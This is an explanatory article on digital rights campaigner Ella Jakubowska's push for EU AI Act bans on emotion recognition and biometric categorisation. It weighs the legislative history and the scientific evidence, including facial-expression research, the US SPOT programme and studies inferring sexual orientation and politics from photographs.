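# Ella Jakubowska on emotion recognition and biometric categorisation in the EU AI Act

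## Jakubowska, the two technologies and the AI Act

Ella Jakubowska is a digital rights campaigner and Head of Policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of rights groups. While the European Union negotiated its 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), she led EDRi's advocacy on biometrics, technologies that use people's faces, voices, gait and other bodily features. She argued for bans on emotion recognition software, which she called pseudoscience, and on software that sorts people by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation. The Act bans some uses of both technologies but leaves wide gaps for police and border authorities.

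In October 2020 EDRi's *Our Team* page listed Jakubowska as Policy and Campaigns Officer, leading on biometric technologies. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Ella Jakubowska* profile, from 2021 or later, lists her as Policy Advisor, and by June 2023 she was signing articles as Senior Policy Advisor. EDRi (2024) announced her appointment as Head of Policy on 27 February 2024, and its *Our Team* page still listed her in that post in July 2026.

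Much of her work on biometrics ran through Reclaim Your Face, a campaign by civil society groups against what they call biometric mass surveillance. In the campaign's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (spring 2024), Jakubowska explained that the term covers untargeted or arbitrarily targeted surveillance using people's biometric data. The campaign also ran a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal EU petition. According to EDRi's *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* (July 2021), a million verified signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, would oblige the European Commission to meet the organisers and explain whether it would act. In EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), Jakubowska counted eighty organisations and a quarter of a million people as supporters.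 That is far short of a million, so any influence the campaign had on the Act came through ordinary lobbying and public pressure.

Only some of what EDRi published on the Act is evidence of Jakubowska's own views. She signed some articles, though even in those she mostly wrote "we". EDRi published others without a byline, and the most detailed demands came from coalitions in which EDRi was one of several drafters.

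### Emotion recognition, categorisation and identification

The technologies in dispute all rely on biometric data. *Article 3* of the Act, in the unofficial copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines these as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprint data. Unlike the definition in the EU's general data protection law, this one does not require that the data allow or confirm someone's unique identification. According to *Recital 14*, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, biometric data can be used to identify people, categorise them or recognise their emotions. A single camera could in principle do all three, and the Act distinguishes the systems by their purpose.

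The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. An example is call-centre software that scores how angry callers are from the sound of their voices. Software that judges anger only from the wording of a written complaint is not covered, because the wording is not biometric data. The Act's recitals include happiness, anger and shame among their examples of emotions, and exclude physical states such as pain or fatigue. The inclusion of intentions matters for policing because it brings in systems said to detect hostile intent.

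A biometric categorisation system uses biometric data to assign people to categories such as sex, age or ethnicity. One example is a shop camera system that estimates whether a customer is a man or a woman so that a screen can show a matching advertisement. The shop does not need to identify the customer. The AI Act's definition excludes systems that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons.

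Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The standard example is a street camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watch list. The Act separates "real-time" identification, which happens without significant delay, from "post" identification, such as a search through recorded footage. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not remote identification, because the phone only checks whether the user is who they claim to be. The Act calls this biometric verification.

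A system need not work to meet any of these definitions. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so a product marketed as an anger detector is an emotion recognition system even if its scores are meaningless. This matters for Jakubowska's argument because emotion scores are hard to contest. In EDRi's *Emotion (Mis)Recognition* (2023), Jakubowska and Vidushi Marda, who wrote for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, argued that individuals have no way to disprove what such a system reports about them. If a street camera wrongly matches someone to a watch list, that person can at least show an identity document.

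### How the Act sorts uses of AI

The Act sorts AI by risk, and the same software can fall into different categories depending on who uses it and on whom. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices. The Act permits high-risk systems if they meet requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Some systems also carry transparency duties under Article 50. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* gives chatbots and AI-generated images as examples, and says that the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must inform people subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The Act leaves most other AI, such as spam filters, largely unregulated.

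*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a call centre that tracks its employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition as an example of a banned use. The ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions, and callers are not employees, so software that scores callers' anger is classed as high-risk instead. The call centre must also tell callers about it.

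For campaigners, what matters most is whether a system is prohibited or classed as high-risk. Documentation and oversight can make a sound tool safer, but they do little for a tool that does not measure what its seller claims. EDRi called the high-risk safeguards "disappointingly weak" in its July 2021 article. Jakubowska went further in spring 2024, writing that the Act "legitimises" these practices by allowing them in a range of contexts.

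Her complaint is too strong as a statement of law. The list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), covers biometric systems only in so far as Union or national law permits their use, so listing a system does not authorise it. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, had already stressed in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), on the first draft, that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful. But they also feared that people would read the classification as permission, and asked legislators to correct that impression. Her complaint is plausible as a prediction about the market, because a vendor whose product meets the Act's requirements and bears the CE mark can presumably sell it to a police force more easily than a vendor without the mark.

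### From the Commission's proposal to the final law

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, treated emotion recognition and biometric categorisation mainly as a matter of disclosure. Article 1, as reproduced in a working document of the Council of the European Union, puts them under transparency rules together with chatbots and manipulated images. The consultancy EY summarised the duty as making people aware that such a system is in operation.

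EDRi complained in July 2021 that the draft did not even rate the two technologies as high-risk. That was right about biometric categorisation but not quite right about emotion recognition. *Remote biometric identification and emotion recognition in the context of law enforcement*, an article on the EU criminal law site eucrim, points out that the Commission did class police use of emotion recognition as high-risk. Employers and shops would only have had to tell people they were using it.

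The Commission proposed to prohibit only one biometric practice, live remote identification by police in public places, with exceptions. Jakubowska wrote in 2023 that these exceptions would have let police use cameras on every street to look for crimes including the smuggling of exotic plants.

The first heavyweight criticism came from the regulators. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In their joint opinion of 18 June 2021, which was advisory, they asked for much broader prohibitions:

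- On remote identification, they called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, in any context. They named faces, gait, fingerprints, DNA, voice and keystrokes.
- On biometric categorisation, they recommended a ban for public and private bodies alike on sorting people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground on which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination.
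- On emotion recognition, they considered its use "highly undesirable" and wanted a prohibition, except for certain well-specified health or research purposes and with safeguards.

The opinion argues the first of these at length. To find a few suspects in a railway station, a system must process the data of everyone who passes through. Searching footage after a political protest can deter people from protesting as much as live identification can. The number of suspects will almost always be high enough to justify leaving the system on. The EDPB and EDPS devote only one sentence to emotion recognition, and the only reason they give is that it is "undesirable". They come closest to Jakubowska's pseudoscience argument in the paragraph on categorisation, where they extend the proposed ban to AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven" and give the polygraph as an example. EDRi said that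 the EU institutions' reports of that summer echoed its own main critiques. That is fair as a description of the conclusions, but the opinion contains no detailed argument against emotion recognition that campaigners could use.

On 30 November 2021 a coalition of civil society groups published its demands for the whole Act in a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021). The statement gives the number of supporters as 114 organisations, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) gives it as EDRi and 119 others. EDRi drafted the joint statement with eight organisations, including Access Now, the European Disability Forum and Fair Trials.

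In May 2022 the coalition published papers proposing specific amendments, which EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* lists with their lead drafters. Access Now, EDRi and the European Disability Forum led the drafting of the paper on emotion recognition, which asked for a comprehensive prohibition with a limited exemption for assistive technologies for people with disabilities. That exemption would have allowed fewer uses than the regulators' exception for health and research. Access Now and EDRi led the drafting of the paper on categorisation, which sought to prohibit all remote categorisation in publicly accessible spaces and discriminatory categorisation anywhere.

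The European Parliament moved a long way towards these demands. Lead members of two committees brokered a deal in early 2023, and on 14 June the full Parliament adopted it as its negotiating position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. By the official summary, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Jakubowska's account of the vote, the biometric bans covered:

- real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, without exceptions;
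- post remote biometric identification, except by law enforcement for the prosecution of serious crimes and with judicial authorisation;
- the sale or use of biometric categorisation systems that sort people by sensitive or protected attributes (the summary names gender, race, ethnic origin, citizenship status, religion and political orientation), or by inferring them;
- emotion recognition systems in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and educational institutions;
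- the building of facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures of faces online or from CCTV.

Remaining uses of biometric identification, categorisation and emotion recognition would have been high-risk.

The biometric bans had less support than the 499 votes suggest. Members voted on several of them separately, and Jakubowska reported majorities of 38 to 94 votes. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed at the last minute to remove or weaken the bans on public facial recognition. A proposal to extend the biometric bans to the kind of behavioural profiling France planned for the 2024 Olympics fell 27 votes short.

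Jakubowska called the vote the campaign's biggest achievement to date, but she also criticised Parliament's position. She wanted a full ban on post identification. She thought Parliament's reasoning on emotion recognition supported a wider ban than the one it had adopted. If the technology is intrusive, discriminatory and rests on "flimsy pseudo-scientific assumptions", she argued, it seems incoherent to ban it in some sectors and allow it in others. She also doubted how far the prohibitions would protect migrants.

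Parliament still had to agree a text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Council's position had wider exceptions and weaker safeguards than the Commission's draft, by Jakubowska's account, although Austria and Germany openly disagreed with it on biometric surveillance. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. The ban on emotion recognition still covered workplaces and educational institutions, but no longer covered law enforcement and border management, where the Commission had seen a high risk from the start. The ban on biometric categorisation remained, but its shorter list of traits no longer included gender, as the copy of Article 5 published by the compliance firm Prighter shows.

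The European Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, well before most of the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, has since amended the Act to postpone some obligations and prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

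## Why Jakubowska calls emotion recognition pseudoscience

Jakubowska set out her scientific objection in the article she wrote with Vidushi Marda, which EDRi posted on 2 February 2023, four months before Parliament voted for its partial ban. The charge was not new. ARTICLE 19's *Emotional Entanglement*, an earlier report on the Chinese market, had already called the technology pseudoscientific. Marda and Jakubowska turned the charge into an argument with several steps:

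1. Emotion recognition software claims to reveal an inner emotional state. That makes it a different kind of product from a heart monitor, which infers one physical condition from another.
2. Commercial systems, especially those that analyse faces, rest largely on Basic Emotion Theory, the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman. In their summary, the theory holds that there is a reliable link between outward expression and inner feeling, that emotions briefly "leak" onto the face in micro-expressions, and that people display emotions in the same way in every culture.
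3. The evidence contradicts all three claims. Emotions take their meaning from culture, micro-expressions are too brief to be a dependable sign, and a large review in 2019 found no reliable relationship between faces and feelings. A US airport programme built on similar ideas also failed.
4. More training cannot rescue the software, because the link it looks for does not exist. These technologies, they write, "by definition, will never do what they claim to do".
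5. Even without this flaw, the technology would violate human dignity, because it sorts people into arbitrary categories that concern the most intimate parts of their lives. It needs constant surveillance, and it threatens privacy, free expression and the right against self-incrimination. Because people cannot disprove its verdicts, it gives employers, police and border guards still more power over them. Neurodivergent people, whose faces may not match a developer's idea of anger or fear, are especially exposed.

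The claim about commercial systems was fair for at least one large vendor. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, quote a Microsoft web page that described emotions such as anger and contempt as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Many psychologists in Ekman's tradition hold a less crude view, that the scowl is the typical expression of anger but people depart from it because of manners, culture or self-control. Barrett and colleagues tested the cruder version, which they call the common view, and wrote that their review was not a referendum on Ekman's theory. Their findings can therefore count heavily against a product that infers anger from a scowl, but they don't settle the argument among psychologists.

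### How often faces match feelings

The 2019 review that Marda and Jakubowska rely on covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The reviewers focused on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. For each emotion, they asked whether people make the expected face when they feel it (reliability) and whether they rarely make it otherwise (specificity). They also asked whether the results hold across situations and cultures. They counted a rate of 70 to 90% as strong evidence for the common view, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak.

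The most important figures come from far fewer than 1,000 papers. The psychologists Durán and Fernández-Dols combined 76 studies of 4,487 people in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the rates for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, a magazine article reposted by Pocket, gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who make only some of the movements of a scowl.

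Even when people feel a strong emotion, they often don't show the expected facial expression. In two field studies, researchers recorded whether judo fighters who had just won a match smiled with both their eyes and mouth, which many psychologists take as a sign of real happiness. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled that way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Whether the fighters were interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy they said they were.

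"No reliable relationship" is a defensible summary of this evidence if "reliable" has its technical meaning. A lay reader will probably take it to mean no relationship at all, which is wrong. Barrett and colleagues found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance. They called it "premature" to use the technology to decide what people feel, which is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible.

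The figures above give the probability that an angry person scowls, but a software vendor needs the probability that a scowling person is angry. Suppose software flags every scowl among 1,000 travellers, 40 of whom are angry. If a quarter of the angry travellers scowl, the software flags 10 and misses 30. If 5% of the other 960 also scowl, perhaps because they are concentrating, it flags 48 people who are not angry. (The 5% is an assumption, because most studies do not report this rate.) Then 17% of the flagged travellers are angry, compared with 4% of all travellers. That is better than chance and could be tolerable for comparing how two large audiences react to an advertisement, but it is a poor basis for stopping anyone.

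The cross-cultural evidence against Basic Emotion Theory is mostly about how people interpret faces. Western textbooks label a wide-eyed, gasping face as fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see it as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020) likewise reports little evidence of universal emotion perception in a Tanzanian community. But Barrett and colleagues found no studies that measured how people in remote, small-scale societies spontaneously move their faces during emotional episodes. The claim that everyone expresses emotion in the same way had therefore not been tested in those societies.

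### The failed airport programme

Marda and Jakubowska use Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying in fiscal year 2007, as a practical example. Officers watched passengers in the security queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points got a pat-down, a bag search and casual questioning, which took 13 minutes on average. By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 such officers at 176 airports and had spent about $900 million on the programme.

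The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found little to justify the money spent on SPOT. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) draws on four meta-analyses of more than 400 studies, in which people who judged deception from behaviour were right 54% of the time, about the same as chance. The government's own validation study had found that SPOT caught more high-risk passengers, such as those carrying forged documents, than random selection did. GAO rejected that result, partly because the officers knew which passengers had been selected at random. Of 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective. That criticism is milder than Marda and Jakubowska's statement that trained officers found the programme lacking in scientific validity.

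The auditors recommended limiting the funding until the TSA had valid evidence. The agency later cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and submitted 178 sources to support those that remained. GAO accepted three of the sources, which supported eight of the signs. The TSA ended the programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved the officers into ordinary screening.

The audit also gives some support to the worry about profiling. It describes a 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where passengers chosen for their behaviour seemed more suspicious than randomly chosen ones. When the researchers compared them with passengers of similar appearance, the difference disappeared. They concluded that the programme's apparent success came more from profiling than from observing behaviour.

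SPOT is weaker evidence against software than the article implies. Its officers worked without machines, and they were looking for hostile intent, with emotion only a supposed sign of it. GAO reported more promising, though early, research on automated tools that might combine body movement, vocal stress and micro-expressions. According to a RAND report that GAO cited, frame-by-frame video analysis can link micro-expressions to deception. That analysis took people hours, so it was useless at a checkpoint, but computers can speed it up. The brevity of micro-expressions is therefore a poor reason to dismiss software that looks for them.

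The better reason is that detecting an emotion is different from detecting intent. A 2008 study for the US Department of Defense, also cited by the auditors, found no scientific evidence that bodily signs of fear or nervousness reveal what someone is going to do. Even software that recognised fear perfectly could not distinguish a passenger afraid of arrest from one afraid of flying. This is a serious problem for security uses, including iBorderCtrl, the EU-funded border experiment that Marda and Jakubowska criticise.

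### Research since 2019

Later studies have not settled the dispute. Durán and Fernández-Dols updated their meta-analysis in 2021 and concluded that there was no meaningful association between emotions and the predicted expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same results. They calculated that the association was up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and they questioned some decisions about which studies to include.

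Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a large effect. An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology, where most effects are small, and still be far too weak for judging one job applicant or traveller. Witkower and colleagues give good grounds for thinking that faces carry some information about feelings, but they do not show that a camera can tell whether a particular person is angry.

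The strongest recent evidence for a link between facial expressions and feelings may be *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish between the feelings people reported. This suggests that software can learn patterns missed by the older theory, which matched six emotions to one expression each. But patterns that hold across tens of thousands of videos can still be unreliable for judging what a person feels in any one of them.

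Other work supports Barrett and colleagues. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* (2021) examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. The link between emotion and facial expression also seems to vary by emotion. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (2013), a review of laboratory experiments, found that amusement and smiling matched closely, but people who felt surprise or disgust showed the traditional faces only in a minority of cases. Software therefore probably has a better basis for detecting amusement than disgust.

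Vendors' claims depend on what a person's face does when the person feels something. Nikolic (2026), introducing a collection of new research, notes that most studies have examined how people perceive other people's expressions rather than how they produce their own. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (2025) also criticises the field's reliance on posed, exaggerated faces, which can produce different findings from spontaneous ones.

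This makes "pseudoscience" a reasonable name for the sales claim that software can read emotions from a face alone. EU legislators doubted that claim enough to write their concerns about the science into Recital 44 of the Act. The word does not fit the research field, however, because psychologists there test the link between facial expressions and emotions, publish conflicting estimates and criticise each other's methods.

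### Could better systems work?

Marda and Jakubowska's claim that training can never help is the hardest part of their argument to defend. An emotion recognition system first measures features such as the position of the eyebrows, then matches them with an emotion by comparing them with labelled examples.

Training helps software measure facial movements. Barrett and colleagues reported that software agreed with expert coders on these movements more than 90% of the time under ideal laboratory conditions. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, accuracy was below 83%. Barrett and colleagues expected such software to improve.

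Whether training helps software recognise emotions depends on the labels in the training data. If the labels come from people who looked at photographs and guessed the emotion, more data will make the software better at predicting what onlookers would guess. Even if it agreed with them perfectly, it would share all their mistakes. If the labels come from what the people in the videos said they felt, the software may learn a real connection between how people appear and what they feel, which the definition of emotion recognition does not rule out.

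There is still no independent way to check an emotion recognition system's result. No pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity identifies anger reliably across studies, and the skin's electrical conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Researchers therefore rely on people's own reports, which are imperfect. This makes it hard for a vendor to prove that its product works. It also somewhat weakens the case against the technology, since poor measures of emotion may make the link between faces and feelings look weaker than it is.

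Part of the criticism does not apply to systems that combine face, voice and context. Marda and Jakubowska criticise Basic Emotion Theory mainly as it is used in facial analysis, and Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that people express emotion with the whole body and in context. Barrett and colleagues thought that many weak signals together might identify emotions with high reliability and specificity, particularly if the system learned one person's habits. They proposed recording posture, gait, tone of voice, gaze, bodily changes and brain activity, along with the person's surroundings and companions.

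This was a plan for research, and a shop or police force could not easily carry it out. Adding a microphone to a camera would fall far short of what the plan requires. The plan would also require following someone closely across many situations, so the version of the technology most likely to work is also the most intrusive.

### The "useless yet invasive" objection

Daniel Castro, in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?* (2023), accuses the critics of contradicting themselves by sometimes complaining that the technology reads people's inner thoughts without permission and sometimes calling it snake oil. He argues that if it does not work, it cannot violate privacy.

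He is right about one kind of harm, because software that assigns emotions at random does not expose what anyone feels. But most of the harms do not depend on accuracy. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), a submission from a US privacy group, points out that harms to privacy and autonomy exist whether or not the product is effective. The system still collects sensitive data about people's bodies, and people who know they are being watched may still guard their faces and speech.

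False verdicts do further damage when people act on them. Some American schools have installed microphones sold as aggression detectors. EPIC cites a 2019 test by the news organisation ProPublica in which coughing, cheering and loud laughter set one of them off. A pupil may therefore have to deal with a security guard because of a cough that revealed no anger. Innocent passengers whom SPOT officers picked out were also searched, even though the officers had not discovered what they were thinking. These cases answer Castro's dilemma, provided critics specify the harm they mean. Marda and Jakubowska do not always do this. The right against self-incrimination, for example, is most clearly at stake if a machine can extract the truth from an unwilling suspect.

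Castro also points out that teachers and sales clerks respond to people's emotions all the time, and that the software's mistakes reflect how complicated emotions are. Both points are true, but a clerk who misjudges a customer can notice and correct the mistake, while a score may reach a decision-maker who never met the person. His proposal that government laboratories test the products is harder to dismiss, because testing would show whether accuracy had improved, a possibility Marda and Jakubowska rule out in advance. The auditors' approach to SPOT seems better than either position because they left open whether behaviour detection could ever work and put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted to use it.

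### The exemption for disabled people

The claim that emotion recognition can never work is also hard to reconcile with the assistive exemption in the coalition's 2022 paper, which EDRi helped to draft. If the software cannot recognise emotions, an app that tells a blind woman her friend is sad will mislead her too. The 2023 article Jakubowska signed simply calls for a ban.

Supporters of the technology say it could help some people. Castro mentions blind people and the estimated 10% of the population who have difficulty identifying emotions. Welker, in *Can the EU AI Act embrace people's needs while redefining algorithms?*, adds social robots for autistic children. But these benefits are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues note that teaching autistic people to match standard faces with emotions does not carry over well to real life, and a device that relies on the same standard faces could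 have the same weakness.

One solution is for the device to report only visible expressions. "Your friend is smiling" is useful to a blind person and leaves the interpretation to someone who knows the friend. A device limited to such descriptions would arguably not be doing emotion recognition.

The coalition could also defend the exemption on the grounds that the disabled person controls the tool. They choose to use it, can ask the friend whether the reading was right, and can switch it off if it keeps failing. A job applicant has none of these options. This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, although the friend may not have agreed to the analysis either. But this defence rests on power and consent, and it assumes that an imperfect signal is sometimes worth having, so anyone who accepts it cannot also hold that the technology is worthless everywhere.

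### What survives if accuracy improves

If a future system almost always matched people's own reports of their feelings, in every culture and for neurodivergent people too, the charge of pseudoscience would no longer apply to it. The complaint about arbitrary categories and much of the worry about discrimination would also no longer apply.

The privacy and self-incrimination objections would become stronger. An employer could learn about resentment a worker chose to hide, and a suspect's silence would offer less protection. Constant monitoring would still discourage people from expressing themselves. Mistakes might become harder to contest, because officials would have more reason to trust the machine than the person denying its result. A duty to inform people would not help much. Access Now had already objected in its *Submission to the European Commission’s adoption consultation on the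 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the harms of these systems do not mainly come from people being unaware of them.

If emotion recognition became accurate, the rights argument would still stand, but it would not support a total ban so easily. Legislators would have to weigh the benefits against the harms for each use, whereas a tool that does not work has no benefits to weigh. They might reasonably forbid it in police interviews and allow it in a patient's own medical device. Jakubowska's objection that a sector-by-sector ban is incoherent is strongest while the science is bad, because the readings are then unreliable in shops as well as in police stations.

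## Sorting people by sensitive traits: the ban she sought and the ban adopted

*Joint civil society amendments to the Artificial Intelligence Act*, the coalition's paper published by Access Now in May 2022 and updated in January 2023, makes the fullest case against biometric categorisation. Jakubowska was one of its two named contacts, so it is good evidence of what she lobbied for, though not of her own wording.

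The coalition wanted to add two bans to Article 5:

- **Public spaces, work and education.** Nobody could use a biometric categorisation system in publicly accessible spaces, workplaces (including hiring) or educational settings, whatever the categories.
- **AI physiognomy.** Nobody could sell or use, in any setting, an AI system that sorts people by sensitive or protected traits or infers those traits.

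The coalition called trait inference the racist and discredited descendant of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) traces the practice through Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century criminologist who claimed to recognise criminals by their features, to Nazi officials who measured skulls and noses to classify people by race. This history explains the alarm, but it cannot show that a modern system is wrong. Michal Kosinski, the Stanford psychologist whose studies revived the dispute, argued in The Debrief's *Disturbing Study Says Facial Recognition Can Determine Political Affiliation* that physiognomists had no support for their claims, but that this does not make all of the claims false.

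The coalition also argued that software that sorts people by ethnicity or disability makes it easy to treat them worse. It said that even sorting by sex harms people who do not conform to gender norms, and that a system may misread disabled people because of an unusual movement, voice or expression. It also warned about proxies, since a police force that may not sort people by race could sort them by hair colour and get much the same result. This is the best reason for banning every category in public spaces, because people can get around a list of forbidden traits by using a feature that is not on it. However, the ban would also have stopped a museum from counting its visitors by age group.

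### Biometrics-based data

The Commission's 2021 draft counted data as biometric only if they could uniquely identify someone or confirm their identity. The coalition saw a loophole, because software that guesses a person's sex from the smell of sweat, or groups people by skin colour, may use data that could not identify anyone. Its vendor could then argue that the rules on biometric categorisation did not apply.

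The coalition's solution was a new term, biometrics-based data, for physical, physiological or behavioural signals that "may or may not" identify a person. The coalition also proposed a recital clarifying that a score on a skin-type scale counts as a category, and that using hair colour to guess ethnic origin counts as inference.

Legislators closed most of this gap by leaving the identification condition out of Article 3(34), so the Act did not need a second term. Recital 14 creates some doubt, because under it biometric data should be interpreted in the light of the data protection definition, which still contains the condition, and a vendor could try to rely on that. But a recital cannot override an article, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) confirm the broader definition, listing odour, DNA, gait and typing rhythm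 as possible sources. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

The adopted ban also leaves out clothing. According to the guidelines, sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation. The term "biometrics-based data" would probably not have covered a headscarf either, since a headscarf is not a bodily signal. But the coalition's physiognomy ban extended to "other AI systems", so it would have covered software that infers religion from clothing. This gap matters more in practice than the smell of sweat, because a headscarf or a party badge is a far better clue to someone's beliefs than the shape of their jaw, which the adopted ban does cover.

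### Predicting sexuality and politics from faces

The coalition quoted a biometrics trade association to show that trait inference is unscientific. The association had said that nobody can infer sexual orientation from "a mathematical template of the face". Kosinski and his colleague Yilun Wang had tested almost exactly this claim. They used existing facial recognition software to turn each face in more than 35,000 photographs from a dating website into a string of numbers, then trained a classifier to distinguish gay from straight people by those numbers.

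Given a photograph of one gay and one straight person, the classifier correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, where guessing would score 50%. With five photographs of each person, the scores rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women. All the people in the photographs were white Americans. In *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, Kosinski (2021) applied a similar method to more than a million people. It correctly distinguished the conservative from the liberal in 72% of pairs. When both people were of the same age, sex and ethnicity, accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points on average.

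The main dispute is about what the software detects. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, argue that it picks up grooming and photographic style. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and used the answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. Asking only about eyeshadow gave 63% accuracy. Adding six more yes/no questions, such as those about make-up, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, raised it to 70%, about the same as the software achieved from one photograph. They also suggested that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look bigger.

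Two later studies reproduced the predictions but also gave the critics considerable support. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, used 20,910 new dating photographs and reached 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. When he blurred the pictures so heavily that little but colour remained, accuracy was still 63% and 72%. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked the photographs until only a thin border of background was left. The border alone predicted orientation better than chance, so at least part of the signal comes from the picture rather than the face. Some of Leuner's other results weaken the critics' case. He found no correlation between sexual orientation and head angle, which counts against the selfie theory. His models also gave the same answer when a person changed their glasses, make-up or facial hair, though he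 tested this on only a few portraits.

The best evidence linking the face itself to a sensitive trait concerns political orientation. In *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*, Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) photographed 591 people in a laboratory. The participants wore black T-shirts, removed make-up and jewellery, shaved, tied back their hair and kept a neutral expression. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and ethnicity, the software's predictions correlated with political orientation at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Human raters' predictions correlated at 0.21. When the researchers applied the model to photographs of 3,401 politicians, the correlation was about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2%.

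Grooming therefore does not explain everything, at least for politics. But the link is weak, and the researchers found it among people recruited at one American university, with an average age of 22. Nobody in these studies ran the same controlled test for sexual orientation. The trade association was wrong if it meant that a face template carries no information about such traits. "Physiognomy" is still a fair name for a product whose seller claims to see a person's politics or criminal tendencies in their bone structure, but not for the finding that people's photographs reveal more than they intended.

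### Does the ban need the software to fail?

In their reply to critics of *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, Kosinski and Wang say that their results terrified them and that they published to warn gay people, not to promote the technology. They give an example in which a classifier ranks 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, by how likely they are to be gay, with the accuracy it reached from five photographs per person. Of the 100 men it ranks highest, 47 are gay and 53 are straight.

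Those numbers fall short of any ordinary standard of proof, but a persecutor could still use them. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that criminalise same-sex activity and six UN member states that punish it with death. Police in such a country could find two thirds of the gay men in the group by investigating a tenth of it. They would also put the 53 straight men under suspicion for nothing. More accurate software would wrongly flag fewer straight men, but it would also expose more gay men.

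The case for a ban is therefore stronger here than for emotion recognition, where an accurate tool could have some benefits. It is hard to think of a comparable benefit when a shop, employer or police force infers someone's sexuality or politics without asking, since people who want others to know can tell them. Campaigners would do better to argue for the ban on grounds of privacy and discrimination than on grounds of pseudoscience, because one good laboratory study can weaken the pseudoscience argument without affecting the other two.

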